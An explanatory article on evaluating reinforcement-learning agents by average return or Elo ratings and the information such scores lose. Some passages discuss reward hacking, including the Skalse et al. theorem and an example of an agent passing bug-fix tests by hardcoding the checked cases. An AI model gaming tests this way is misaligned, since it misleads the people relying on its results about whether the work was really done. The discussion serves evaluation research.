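# Evaluating reinforcement-learning agents by reward or Elo alone, and what single scores hide

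## How reinforcement-learning agents are scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a computer network. At each step, it observes the environment and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent is trained to maximize its total reward over time. Researchers have used this method to build strong Go and chess programs, and now also use it to refine large language models.

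*Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation (Ding, 2026), describes the central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving open how the agent reaches it. A researcher who specifies only a reward can therefore measure how much reward the trained agent collects, but has no description of the intended behaviour to compare the agent with. Most published work accordingly judges an agent by a score, a single number that summarises its performance. The score is usually either the reward the agent collects or a rating fitted to its wins and losses.

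### Reward and return

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and it often gives probabilities for the possible actions instead of one fixed choice. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game of Pong. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in an episode, and its total reward is the return.

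Often the total counts later rewards for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. Training then aims at the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. E is an average over everything that can vary between episodes: the starting state, chance events in the environment, and randomness in the policy. Researchers can't calculate this average exactly outside toy problems, so they run the agent for many episodes and take the mean, which is called the average return.

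For example, an agent in a game of at most three steps could either pick up a coin worth 1 at the first step, which ends the game, or walk past it and reach a chest worth 4 at the third. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the coin gives a return of 1 and the chest gives 0 + 0 + 0.25 × 4, which is also 1, so the return doesn't distinguish the two trajectories. The chest's return is 3.24 with γ = 0.9 and 4 without discounting.

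In practice, γ is much closer to 1. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used 0.999, at which a reward a thousand steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain that discounting is necessary if episodes can go on for ever, because the sum of rewards might otherwise grow without limit. Some researchers also discount to make training more stable. When neither reason applies, γ is usually 1.

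The score a paper reports may differ from the quantity that training maximised. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that agents for Atari games train on discounted reward while papers report undiscounted reward. In the coin-and-chest game with γ = 0.5, two policies would earn the same discounted reward, but one's published score would be four times the other's. Because Atari points vary so much in size, the standard training recipe also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent receives the same reward for gaining 1 point as for gaining 1,000, while the published score counts the points in full. Castro thinks the discounting mismatch may be desirable as a kind of test condition, but asks researchers to state both discount factors.

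### Comparing scores across Atari games

An agent's return is measured in the units of the game it plays. In Pong it lies between −21 and 21, while in Breakout a good agent scores in the hundreds, so a plain average of the two would mostly measure Breakout. The problem became pressing with the Arcade Learning Environment, a software interface to Atari 2600 games that has been a common test bed for over a decade. The paper that introduced it, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), tested dividing each score by that of an agent pressing buttons at random. In Freeway the random agent scores close to 0, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent's result exceeded 1.

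The remedy that stuck uses two reference points. When DeepMind presented its deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, gave the formula for what researchers now call the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The normalised score sets random play at 0% and the human player at 100%. For Breakout, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists 1.6 points for random play, 27.9 for the human and 303.9 for DQN. DQN's normalised score is therefore 100 × (303.9 − 1.6) / (27.9 − 1.6), or about 1,149%.

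That figure depends on details that are rarely reported with it, such as how episodes start. The episodes behind it began from positions in a human's game. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives DQN 1,327% on Breakout when each episode opens with a few idle moves instead. The formula can also exaggerate differences between agents when its denominator, the gap between the human and random scores, is small. In the basketball game Double Dunk, the human scored −14.4 and random play −16.0, a gap of only 1.6 points. DQN scored −21.6 and a refined version, Double DQN, scored −6.4. The formula converts these scores to −350% and 600%, so a difference of about 15 points in the game becomes 950 percentage points.

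The "human" reference is also only one person, a professional games tester employed by DeepMind. *The Arcade Learning Environment* had already warned that people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring outside knowledge that an agent lacks. The measure is still useful because it puts some sixty games on a roughly common scale. Castro reports that the field has largely converged on it, with results pooled over many games and several training runs.

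### Ratings from wins and losses

In a two-player game such as chess the result is a win, a draw or a loss, and how often an agent wins depends on whom it meets. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a rating system for human players that deals with this, and developers of game-playing programs took it over. Each player has a rating, and the ratings predict results. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, the predicted probability that A wins is

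p = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Under Elo, an agent's expected score against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 200-point lead gives the higher-rated agent 76%. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, as *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between objects designed by AI models, states for its own ratings.

After a game the ratings move towards the result:

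new a = a + K × (S − p)

S is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and a draw usually counts as one half. K scales each rating update. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues note that K = 16 or K = 32 reproduces Elo's original updates. *AlphaViT* (2024), which rates board-game programs, uses K = 8.

Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1400, and K is 32. The formula gives A a 76% chance of winning. If A wins, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.76), about 7.7 points, and B loses the same amount, which leaves them at 1607.7 and 1392.3. If B wins, B gains 24.3 points and A loses 24.3, which leaves A at 1575.7 and B at 1424.3. If A keeps winning 76% of the games, the many small gains and few large losses cancel, and the ratings stay the same on average. A rating is thus a fitted value at which predictions and results agree overall. Predictions for particular pairs can still be bad, and Balduzzi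 and colleagues show that they fail when results are cyclic, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

Computers let researchers fit all the ratings at once from a tournament's results, so they now tend to do this instead of updating ratings after each game. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same win-probability formula as Elo. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so researchers also have to choose an anchor for the scale. *ArtifactArena* sets the average rating to 1000. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) anchors the scale for DeepMind's MuZero to the published ratings of established programs that MuZero played against. Readers therefore can't interpret a rating of 2000 without knowing the pool of players and the anchor.

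Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted Elo to single-player games. They run every agent on the same reserved set of 1,024 game instances. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance wins it, and a tie counts as half a win. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the win rates to get ratings, with the random policy set at zero. The ratings ignore margins, so beating a rival by one point on an instance counts as much as beating it by fifty.

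### Why one number became the standard

Agents are scored by average return in large part because it is convenient. Training requires a reward, so the data already exist before anyone plans an evaluation, and collecting more takes only computing time. MuZero played 1,000 episodes per game for its Atari results, and nobody had to watch them. Describing behaviour takes new work for each environment, because a measure such as how often the agent tunnels through the wall in Breakout doesn't apply to Pong.

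Researchers also need scores to rank agents, which descriptions cannot do. To find good training settings, Zheng and colleagues tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four sizes of network, at each of seven computing budgets. They trained each of the 1,372 combinations several times. Picking the best of so many requires a rule for ordering them, which in practice means using a numerical score.

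Simple scores can also be predictive, which is perhaps the strongest argument for them. In both games that Zheng and colleagues studied, Starpilot and Craftax, the single-player Elo rating of the best agents rose by a nearly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computation. In Starpilot the increase was 241 points, enough for the agent with the larger budget to do better on about four instances in five. From small runs, the researchers predicted ratings at ten times the computation to within about 6 percentage points of win rate. At a hundred times the computation, their predictions were some 80 Elo points too high, an error of 11 percentage points. Average return extrapolated much less accurately in both games. The choice of score therefore matters, but Elo is still a single score, and it guided a training run that reached 54.0% on Craftax, where the best published result had been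 20.6%, though the new run also used more than thirty times as much game experience. The researchers acknowledge that Elo is relative to a closed league of agents and has no direct meaning in terms of the task.

Their paper calls mean episode return the field's common performance metric, and other work from 2026 supports this. Oren and colleagues propose a faster form of look-ahead search and argue for it by showing that it beats or matches rival methods on chess, Go, simulated robots and several puzzles. This is reasonable evidence for a search method meant to make agents stronger. Researchers also still use the Atari normalisation. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the gap between human and random scores to compare results across 26 games.

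### Performance, behaviour and mechanism

All the scores so far measure an agent's performance, or how well it does. One can also study its behaviour, which is what it does, and its mechanism, which is how the computations in its network produce those actions. Castro makes a similar distinction, complaining that the field concentrates too much on how well agents perform and too little on how and why they perform as they do.

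DQN's score of 1,149% on Breakout measures its performance. Kumaran and Hassabis also report that the agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out bricks from the back. This behaviour cannot be inferred from the score, and neither the score nor the behaviour is enough to determine what in the network steers the paddle towards the tunnel.

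A rising score can hide changes in an agent's behaviour. In Craftax, an agent earns reward for defeating enemies and a larger reward for entering a dungeon. Zheng and colleagues counted these achievements separately and found that agents trained with little computation improved mainly by fighting better. With about three times as much computation, agents learned to enter the dungeon and largely stopped fighting. The researchers investigated only because a smaller network had unexpectedly overtaken a larger one, so in this case the scores hinted that something had changed but didn't show what.

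*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language-model agents, explains that two agents can reach identical accuracy on a set of questions while one searches for evidence and the other guesses from memory. Only the agent that searches can be expected to cope with facts it has not memorised. In computer security, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that average reward shows only how well an agent has optimised the reward function it was given, and recommends measuring events in the network itself, such as how often machines come under attack. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with epidemic control, points out that algorithms can have very similar mean rewards even when one of them has explored the environment poorly.

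Lu and colleagues reproduced five Pong agents that learn partly inside a world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue and so serves as a simulator for practice. One of them, Simulus, averaged 20.8 out of a possible 21 in the real game. The researchers then froze its world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, and that policy averaged −11.6 in real Pong. For another agent, STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21.0, the worst possible result. In the frozen simulators, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason. These results come from one training run per agent. An agent can also play well despite a poor simulator, because the world model may only need to be right about situations near the agent's current play, with constant correction from the real game. Experiments partly supported that explanation. The study does show that an agent can achieve a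 nearly perfect return even when a component that helped produce it has serious faults.

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) observe that researchers usually evaluate agents solely by reward or another performance metric such as Elo. They ask how anyone can "trust an agent, if we do not understand how its behavior emerges" from the workings of its network. To investigate, they switched off parts of the network and looked at what changed. Requiring this kind of understanding sets a high bar for trust, since people rely on plenty of things whose inner workings they can't explain, such as medicines and other drivers. They rely on them because of long experience of how they behave in varied conditions, and an average return records very little about how an agent behaves across such conditions.

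## What theory and repeated runs show about average return

Researchers compute a published average return by adding up the rewards in each trajectory, then averaging the totals over many episodes, then over several training runs, and often over a set of tasks. Each step discards different information.

Whether the loss matters depends on what one wants to know about the agent. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of behavioural tests for AI agents, put this in terms of identification. Let M be a score and let φ (phi) be some property of a policy that the evaluator cares about, such as its strategy or its robustness. M does not identify φ if there are two policies A and B with

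M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

A score identifies a property only if agents that differ in the property always differ in the score, so one pair of agents with the same score but a different property is enough to show that it doesn't. A score that fails this strict standard can still be a useful guide to the property, just as height is a useful guide to weight without identifying it.

Cherep and colleagues illustrate the definition with two imaginary agents that pass every test for a bug fix, one by hardcoding the cases the tests check and the other by repairing the underlying fault. They also cite Seyde and colleagues (2021), who restricted the controllers of simulated robots to extreme commands, full on or full off. These controllers matched the return of ordinary ones on standard benchmarks, although such jerky control could damage a real machine.

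### From a trajectory to a sum

Equal-return pairs are extremely common, and the reason lies in how return is calculated. Suppose that an environment has a finite number of states and that the reward depends only on the current state and the action. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be how often the agent takes a in s in an average episode, with later visits counting for less if the return is discounted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build their theory on the following identity:

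J = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The average return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the agent collects it. It is therefore linear in those frequencies, and any two policies with the same sum get the same score, however differently they behave.

In a game where each episode is a single button press, three buttons pay 0, 10 and 20 points. A policy consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so two of them are free. If the average return is 10, the agent must press the 0 and 20 buttons equally often, which leaves only one probability free. The policies that average 10 points form a line, from always pressing the 10 button to pressing the 0 and 20 buttons half the time each.

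With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 40 visit frequencies, one for each state-action pair. Visits to each state must balance arrivals there, which gives 10 equations and leaves 30 free numbers. The policy's action probabilities give the same count, because the four in each state sum to 1, leaving three free in each of 10 states. Skalse and colleagues prove that the two descriptions correspond one to one for policies that give every action some probability. Fixing the average return adds one linear equation, so the policies with that score fill a 29-dimensional slice of the 30-dimensional space. The exceptions are reward functions that give every policy the same return, which remove no dimensions, and scores at the very top or bottom of the range.

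The best possible score can restrict behaviour much more. Only one policy averages 20 points in the button game. In a larger environment with a single best action in every state, the maximum return fixes what the agent does in each state it visits. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of them is possible. At a score slightly below the maximum, agents can again vary in all 29 dimensions, but the slice is small, so the agents in it can't differ much in how often they visit each state. A near-perfect score is therefore better evidence about behaviour under the test conditions than a middling one.

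Average return gives no evidence about states the agent doesn't visit, because their visit frequencies are zero and they add nothing to the sum. Suppose that nothing in the 10-state environment is random and that the best route from the start passes through four states. An agent that follows this route perfectly could have any action probabilities in the other six states, so 18 free numbers could change without affecting its average return. The agent may end up in those six states if a sensor fails or somebody moves the starting point.

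Even a complete description of an agent's behaviour does not show how it chooses its actions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert, each from a different random starting point. Some of the policies behaved identically in the environment but relied on different features of the input.

### When one reward function can stand in for another

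A score usually stands in for a real aim, such as a clean house or a safe journey. Skalse and colleagues treat the real aim as a second reward function and ask when improving the first can never worsen the second. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no change of plan can raise this reward while lowering the value to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

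This robot has just eight policies, but the main theorem covers much larger sets. It assumes finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current step. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open set, meaning roughly that at least one policy can change all its action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. Under these conditions, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies in the set identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all policies meets the open-set requirement. So does the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best return, so the result still holds when only good agents are considered.

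We can see why in the 30-dimensional space of visit frequencies, where each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the directions of two reward functions differ at all, some small policy change raises one return and lowers the other. Only reward functions with the same direction avoid this, and they produce the same ranking.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, where there is always a second reward function that differs from the real aim, is not constant, and never reverses its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof used but did not state: the visit frequencies of the policies must not all lie on one line. The finite case is arguably the relevant one for a results table, since a crude score may well rank five trained agents correctly even though it would misjudge others. Training,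 however, searches through a continuous range of policies, where the main theorem applies.

The theorem also matters less in practice than it might seem to. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if they disagree about which of just two policies is better, even if the disagreement is tiny or no training run would ever find those policies. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable with some care. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions clearly unrelated to the aim, which a test for any disagreement cannot do.

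The same problem arises when the reward is right but the simulator is slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, the simulator and the real environment will essentially always rank some pair of policies differently. It also shows that the reassuring result for finite sets doesn't carry over to imperfect simulators.

### From episodes to a mean

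In the button game, the agent that always gets 10 points and the agent that gets 20 or 0 have the same average return. The choice between them hardly matters in a video game, but it does matter for the kitchen robots described in *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023). One robot cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs on the other days, while the other cooks a decent breakfast every day. The two can have equal average returns, but most people would want the second.

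They define policy reproducibility as the spread of one policy's returns over repeated episodes, and measure it by the absolute deviation, or MAD. To combine it with performance they borrow the lower confidence bound (LCB) from another branch of optimisation:

LCB = average return − α × MAD

The user chooses α (alpha) according to how much steadiness matters. Setting it to 0 gives back the average return.

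Flageat and colleagues introduce MAD as the *mean* absolute deviation, but their formula is for the *median* absolute deviation, and the two give very different results in the button game. Each of the gambler's returns is 10 points from its average, so with the mean version its MAD is 10 and its LCB is 10 − 10α, or 5 at α = 0.5. The steady agent has a MAD of 0 and an LCB of 10, so it wins for any α above zero.

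The median version is the median distance of the returns from the median return. If 256 episodes split exactly evenly, the median return is 10 and the MAD is again 10. But if the gambler wins 129 times and loses 127 times, the median return is 20, more than half of the returns are at distance 0 from it, and the MAD is 0. The LCB then equals the average return of about 10.08, so the gambler beats the steady agent however large α is. An exactly even split happens in only about one evaluation in twenty. Burnt breakfasts likewise have no effect on the MAD if the good breakfasts are all equally good. Flageat and colleagues chose the median because a few freak episodes can't distort it, but for the same reason it misses rare failures. The standard deviation, which they also tried, does register them.

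For their experiments they used two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and added random noise to the actions, observations, rewards, starting positions or network weights. They compared two common algorithms, SAC and TD3, with evolution strategies (ES), which improve a policy by trying out many slightly altered copies of its network. A variant, R-ES, also trained for steady returns. They ran every trained policy for 256 episodes and repeated the training ten times. These are the results for Ant with noisy starting positions:

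| Algorithm | Average return | MAD | LCB at α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 |

(The researchers pooled the ten runs separately for each column, so the columns don't combine exactly.)

SAC has the best average return and R-ES the best LCB, but at α = 2,000 the LCB subtracts 2,000 points of return for each point of spread. SAC's typical deviation was less than 2 points out of more than 7,000, and R-ES overtakes it only once α reaches about 1,300. It is hard to think of a user who would weigh spread that heavily. The result with noisy actions is more persuasive, because SAC's MAD was 119 against 0.55 for R-ES, and the order changes at an α of about 17. On HalfCheetah, plain ES varied more than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise, although Flageat and colleagues write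 that the evolutionary methods were more reproducible in all cases.

They also measured whether a policy behaves similarly from one episode to the next, since returns can be steady even when behaviour varies. For each episode of Ant, they recorded the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and compared every pair of episodes. R-ES was again consistent, although it had trained only for steady returns. Plain ES was less consistent by this measure on other tasks.

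Language-model agents are often scored by pass rate, because each episode ends in either success or failure. An agent with a 50% pass rate might always solve the same half of the tasks, or it might have an even chance on each. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by running each task several times. They measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. The first agent would score 1 and the second close to 0. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, with five runs per task, and found low consistency throughout. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

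In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at 500 programming tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. Across ten identical runs of the full benchmark, the best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The results varied even when the model was set to always choose its most probable output, because small numerical differences in the hardware and software remain. Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text and then often followed different strategies.

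Variation of this size can reverse a ranking. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, ran a GPT agent and a Claude agent three times each on the same 20 simulated worlds. GPT solved 11, 13 and 13, and Claude solved 9, 8 and 12. GPT is probably the stronger agent here, but comparing only its first run with Claude's last would have put Claude ahead.

### From training runs to one figure

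Researchers evaluating a training method must also account for variation between trained agents. They train several agents with the same method and settings, each from a different random seed (a number that determines the network's starting weights and other chance events), and report the mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the method to a breed of rat and the trained agents to individual rats.

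Researchers trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The average return was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250, so hardly any agent's return matched the average.

Error bars don't necessarily show how much agents differ. Most papers show a confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about the mean and would narrow to −425 with enough runs. To show variation, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of agents, say 90%, and stays wide if the agents differ. Anyone who will use a single trained agent needs to know this range.

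Rare failures are even harder to see. In PuddleWorld, another small test environment, about 5% of DQN runs ended very badly, so there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten runs include no such failure. A researcher who does ten runs will usually overestimate the average and underestimate the variation, and no statistical formula can recover a failure that isn't in the data. Patterson and colleagues needed about 30 runs for an accurate average.

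The number of runs required also depends on the size of the improvement one hopes to detect. With the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the standard formula is

runs per method ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ (delta) is the difference. *What Broke & Why* applies this to language-model training, with a σ of 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain then takes 16 runs of each method to establish, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Almost nobody does 99 runs, and many published gains are about 2 points.

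Testing the same agents for longer doesn't replace training more of them. *PAVE* (2026), a robotics paper, trained three agents per task and method and gave each 100 trials, but treats this as a sample of three, not 300. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten seeds for *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, after finding that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Repeated tests of language-model agents usually don't involve retraining the model. The 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected came from three trained models, so they can't show how much retraining one of those models would change the results.

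### From tasks to one aggregate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) changed how the field pools results. The researchers studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent only two or three hours of play per game. Most published comparisons on it used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from these runs to see what other researchers might have reported.

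The usual summary, the median of the 26 human-normalised scores, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable and was biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 3 percentage points between five runs and 100 runs, while SPR's lead over a rival was 8 points. Some comparisons were also unfair because they scored algorithms in different ways. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, but CURL's reported score was the highest it reached during training, while DER's was its score at the end. When DER was scored the same way as CURL, it came out well ahead.

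Neither the median nor the mean is a good summary of performance across many games. An agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without affecting its median, while a single game can have a large effect on the mean. On the full-length Atari benchmark, two algorithms had human-normalised scores above 5,000% in James Bond. Over 55 games, that score adds more than 90 percentage points to each algorithm's mean.

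Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean as a compromise between the mean and the median. It is the average of the scores that remain after pooling all runs on all tasks and dropping the lowest and highest quarters. If eight runs score 0, 5, 60, 90, 100, 150, 160 and 900, their mean is 183, mostly because of the 900. Their interquartile mean is the average of 60, 90, 100 and 150, which is 100. The interquartile mean varies less between samples than the median does, so researchers need fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

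They paired it with a stratified bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling. A computer randomly draws runs for each task, with repeats allowed, then recalculates the aggregate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. They also recommended performance profiles, curves that show what fraction of runs exceeded each score. When they re-examined published results with these tools, many claimed improvements became doubtful, and the ranking of the algorithms depended on which aggregate they used.

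Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals are now common. *FERPO* (2026), which introduces a training algorithm, reports an interquartile mean over 22 simulated control tasks, with 7 to 20 seeds per task and results weighted so that each task counts equally. Its interval is calculated from 10,000 bootstrap samples with the set of tasks fixed, so it reflects variation between seeds but not how the result might have changed with other tasks.

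Patterson and colleagues object to the interquartile mean because it hides failures, and they saw rare catastrophic runs of DQN in nearly every environment they tried, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. In the example above, the interquartile mean would still be 100 if the two worst runs had scored 50 and 55 instead of 0 and 5. They think it is most useful for pooling different environments, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate the result. This seems right, though even then the lowest quarter of scores, which it discards, may come largely from games the agent cannot play. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest a measure that includes those games, the optimality gap, which is how far scores fall short of a target such as human performance. By that measure, recent algorithms that had improved on average seemed to do worse on games where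 they were still below human level.

### Reporting several rewards instead of one

Researchers could preserve more information by reporting a vector of several numbers, such as points scored, energy used and collisions. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, each additional reward function removes another dimension, provided that its return doesn't already follow from the others. Three such functions leave 27 dimensions open, and 30 would determine the visit frequencies completely. But a picture of just ten by ten black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and any list of rewards that people could write down would leave almost all of the dimensions open.

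Cherep and colleagues reject the vector for two reasons. Policies with different strategies can share the same vector, and a property can be included only if somebody has already noticed it and found a way to measure it. Nobody would count hardcoded test answers, for example, before finding an agent that writes them. Behavioural tests have a milder version of the second problem, because the tester has to decide what to vary and what to record, but a person who looks through trajectories can at least notice a property that nobody had planned to measure.

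A separate number is clearly worth having for a property that is already on the list. Tomilin and colleagues report reward and safety cost side by side, and count an agent as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. They include one algorithm that ignores cost, to show roughly how much reward an agent can get without regard for safety. If reward were the only score reported, that algorithm's result would look like an achievement. Each score is still an average, however. An agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth averages 20, and so counts as safe.

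Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but they treat safety as a separate requirement because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average. They also warn that an agent could do well on consistency, robustness and calibration and still pursue goals that its user doesn't share.

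## What theory and match records show about Elo ratings

The full record of a tournament is a table of how often each agent beats every other agent. For eight agents, the table holds 28 win rates, one per pair, and Elo replaces them with eight ratings. Mathematicians have worked out fairly completely what information this loses, and large collections of real games show how much the loss matters in practice.

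### Why different results give the same ratings

Elo ratings stop drifting when the differences between actual and predicted results cancel out. Balduzzi and colleagues state the exact condition for a batch of results in which every pair counts equally. For each agent,

sum of its actual win rates against the others = sum of its predicted win rates against the others

If the win rates are put in a table with one row per agent, the actual and predicted tables must have the same row sums, but the win rate for any single pairing can differ between them.

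Suppose three players play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors. Each always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so each player's win probabilities against the other two add up to 1. They would also add up to 1 if coin tosses decided the games. Elo gives all three players the same rating in both cases and predicts a 50% chance of winning for every game. That is correct for the coin tosses, but in the rock-paper-scissors games the winner is always certain.

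Eight agents have 28 pairwise win rates. The row sums always total 28, so they place only seven independent conditions on those rates. The win rates can still vary in the other 21 dimensions without changing any rating, much as policies can vary without changing their average return.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that if all pairs of agents meet equally often, ranking the agents by their fitted Elo ratings gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. In a round-robin tournament, Elo therefore provides a convenient scale and a set of predictions, but counting wins would give the same ranking.

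### Transitive and cyclic results

To see when the predictions are right, we can turn each win rate p into the rating gap that would predict it:

implied gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Under Elo, a win rate of 90% implies a rating gap of 382 points. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must be rated 763 points above C, and Elo predicts that A wins 98.8% of their games. Elo can match every win rate only if the implied gaps add up in this way for every three agents.

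When they don't, Balduzzi and colleagues split the gaps into two parts, using a theorem from combinatorial Hodge theory, which studies flows on networks. They rate each agent by its average implied gap over the whole pool, counting zero for the agent against itself. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part. The remainder is the cyclic part, which averages to zero over each agent's opponents.

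If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, every agent has a gap of +382 Elo points against one opponent and −382 against the other. All the ratings are therefore zero, and the results are entirely cyclic. If A beats C 90% of the time instead, the ratings are 254, 0 and −254. These ratings predict that A beats B 81% of the time and C 95% of the time. The cyclic part is the leftover gap of 127 points for A over B, B over C and C over A. It remains even though A is plainly the best agent and C the worst, because Balduzzi and colleagues count results as transitive only if the gap between A and C exactly equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

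Their example from real agents comes from Go. DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals, included games between seven versions of it and an older program called Zen. One version used a network that estimates who is winning (the value network), and another used a network that suggests moves (the policy network). These two and Zen formed a cycle:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
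|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from a rating that Balduzzi and colleagues designed to represent cycles. It gives each agent two extra numbers, x and y, and adds a term to the rating gap between agents i and j:

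gap = rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

This gap is in natural-logarithm units, each worth about 174 Elo points. If x and y are an agent's coordinates on a map, three agents spaced evenly around a circle each have an advantage over the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Over all eight programs, Elo's typical error is about 11 percentage points per pairing, and the multidimensional version's is about 5.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the new rating uses three numbers per program, 24 in all, to describe 28 pairings. The comparison also appears to use the same results for fitting and testing. It establishes that the cycle exists and that Elo does not capture it, but not that such a model predicts new games better.

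### Misranking without a cycle

Elo can misrank agents even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) give a family of three-player examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 90% of the time. Player 1 is the favourite in both its matchups but wins 60% on average, while player 2 wins 65% on average (40% against player 1 and 90% against player 3). Elo therefore ranks player 2 first and wrongly predicts that player 2 would beat player 1.

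Whether the ranking is also wrong depends on its purpose. Player 2 would collect more points in a round-robin tournament with these players, and is the better choice for a single match against an unknown member of the pool. But the ratings are misleading as a guide to who beats whom.

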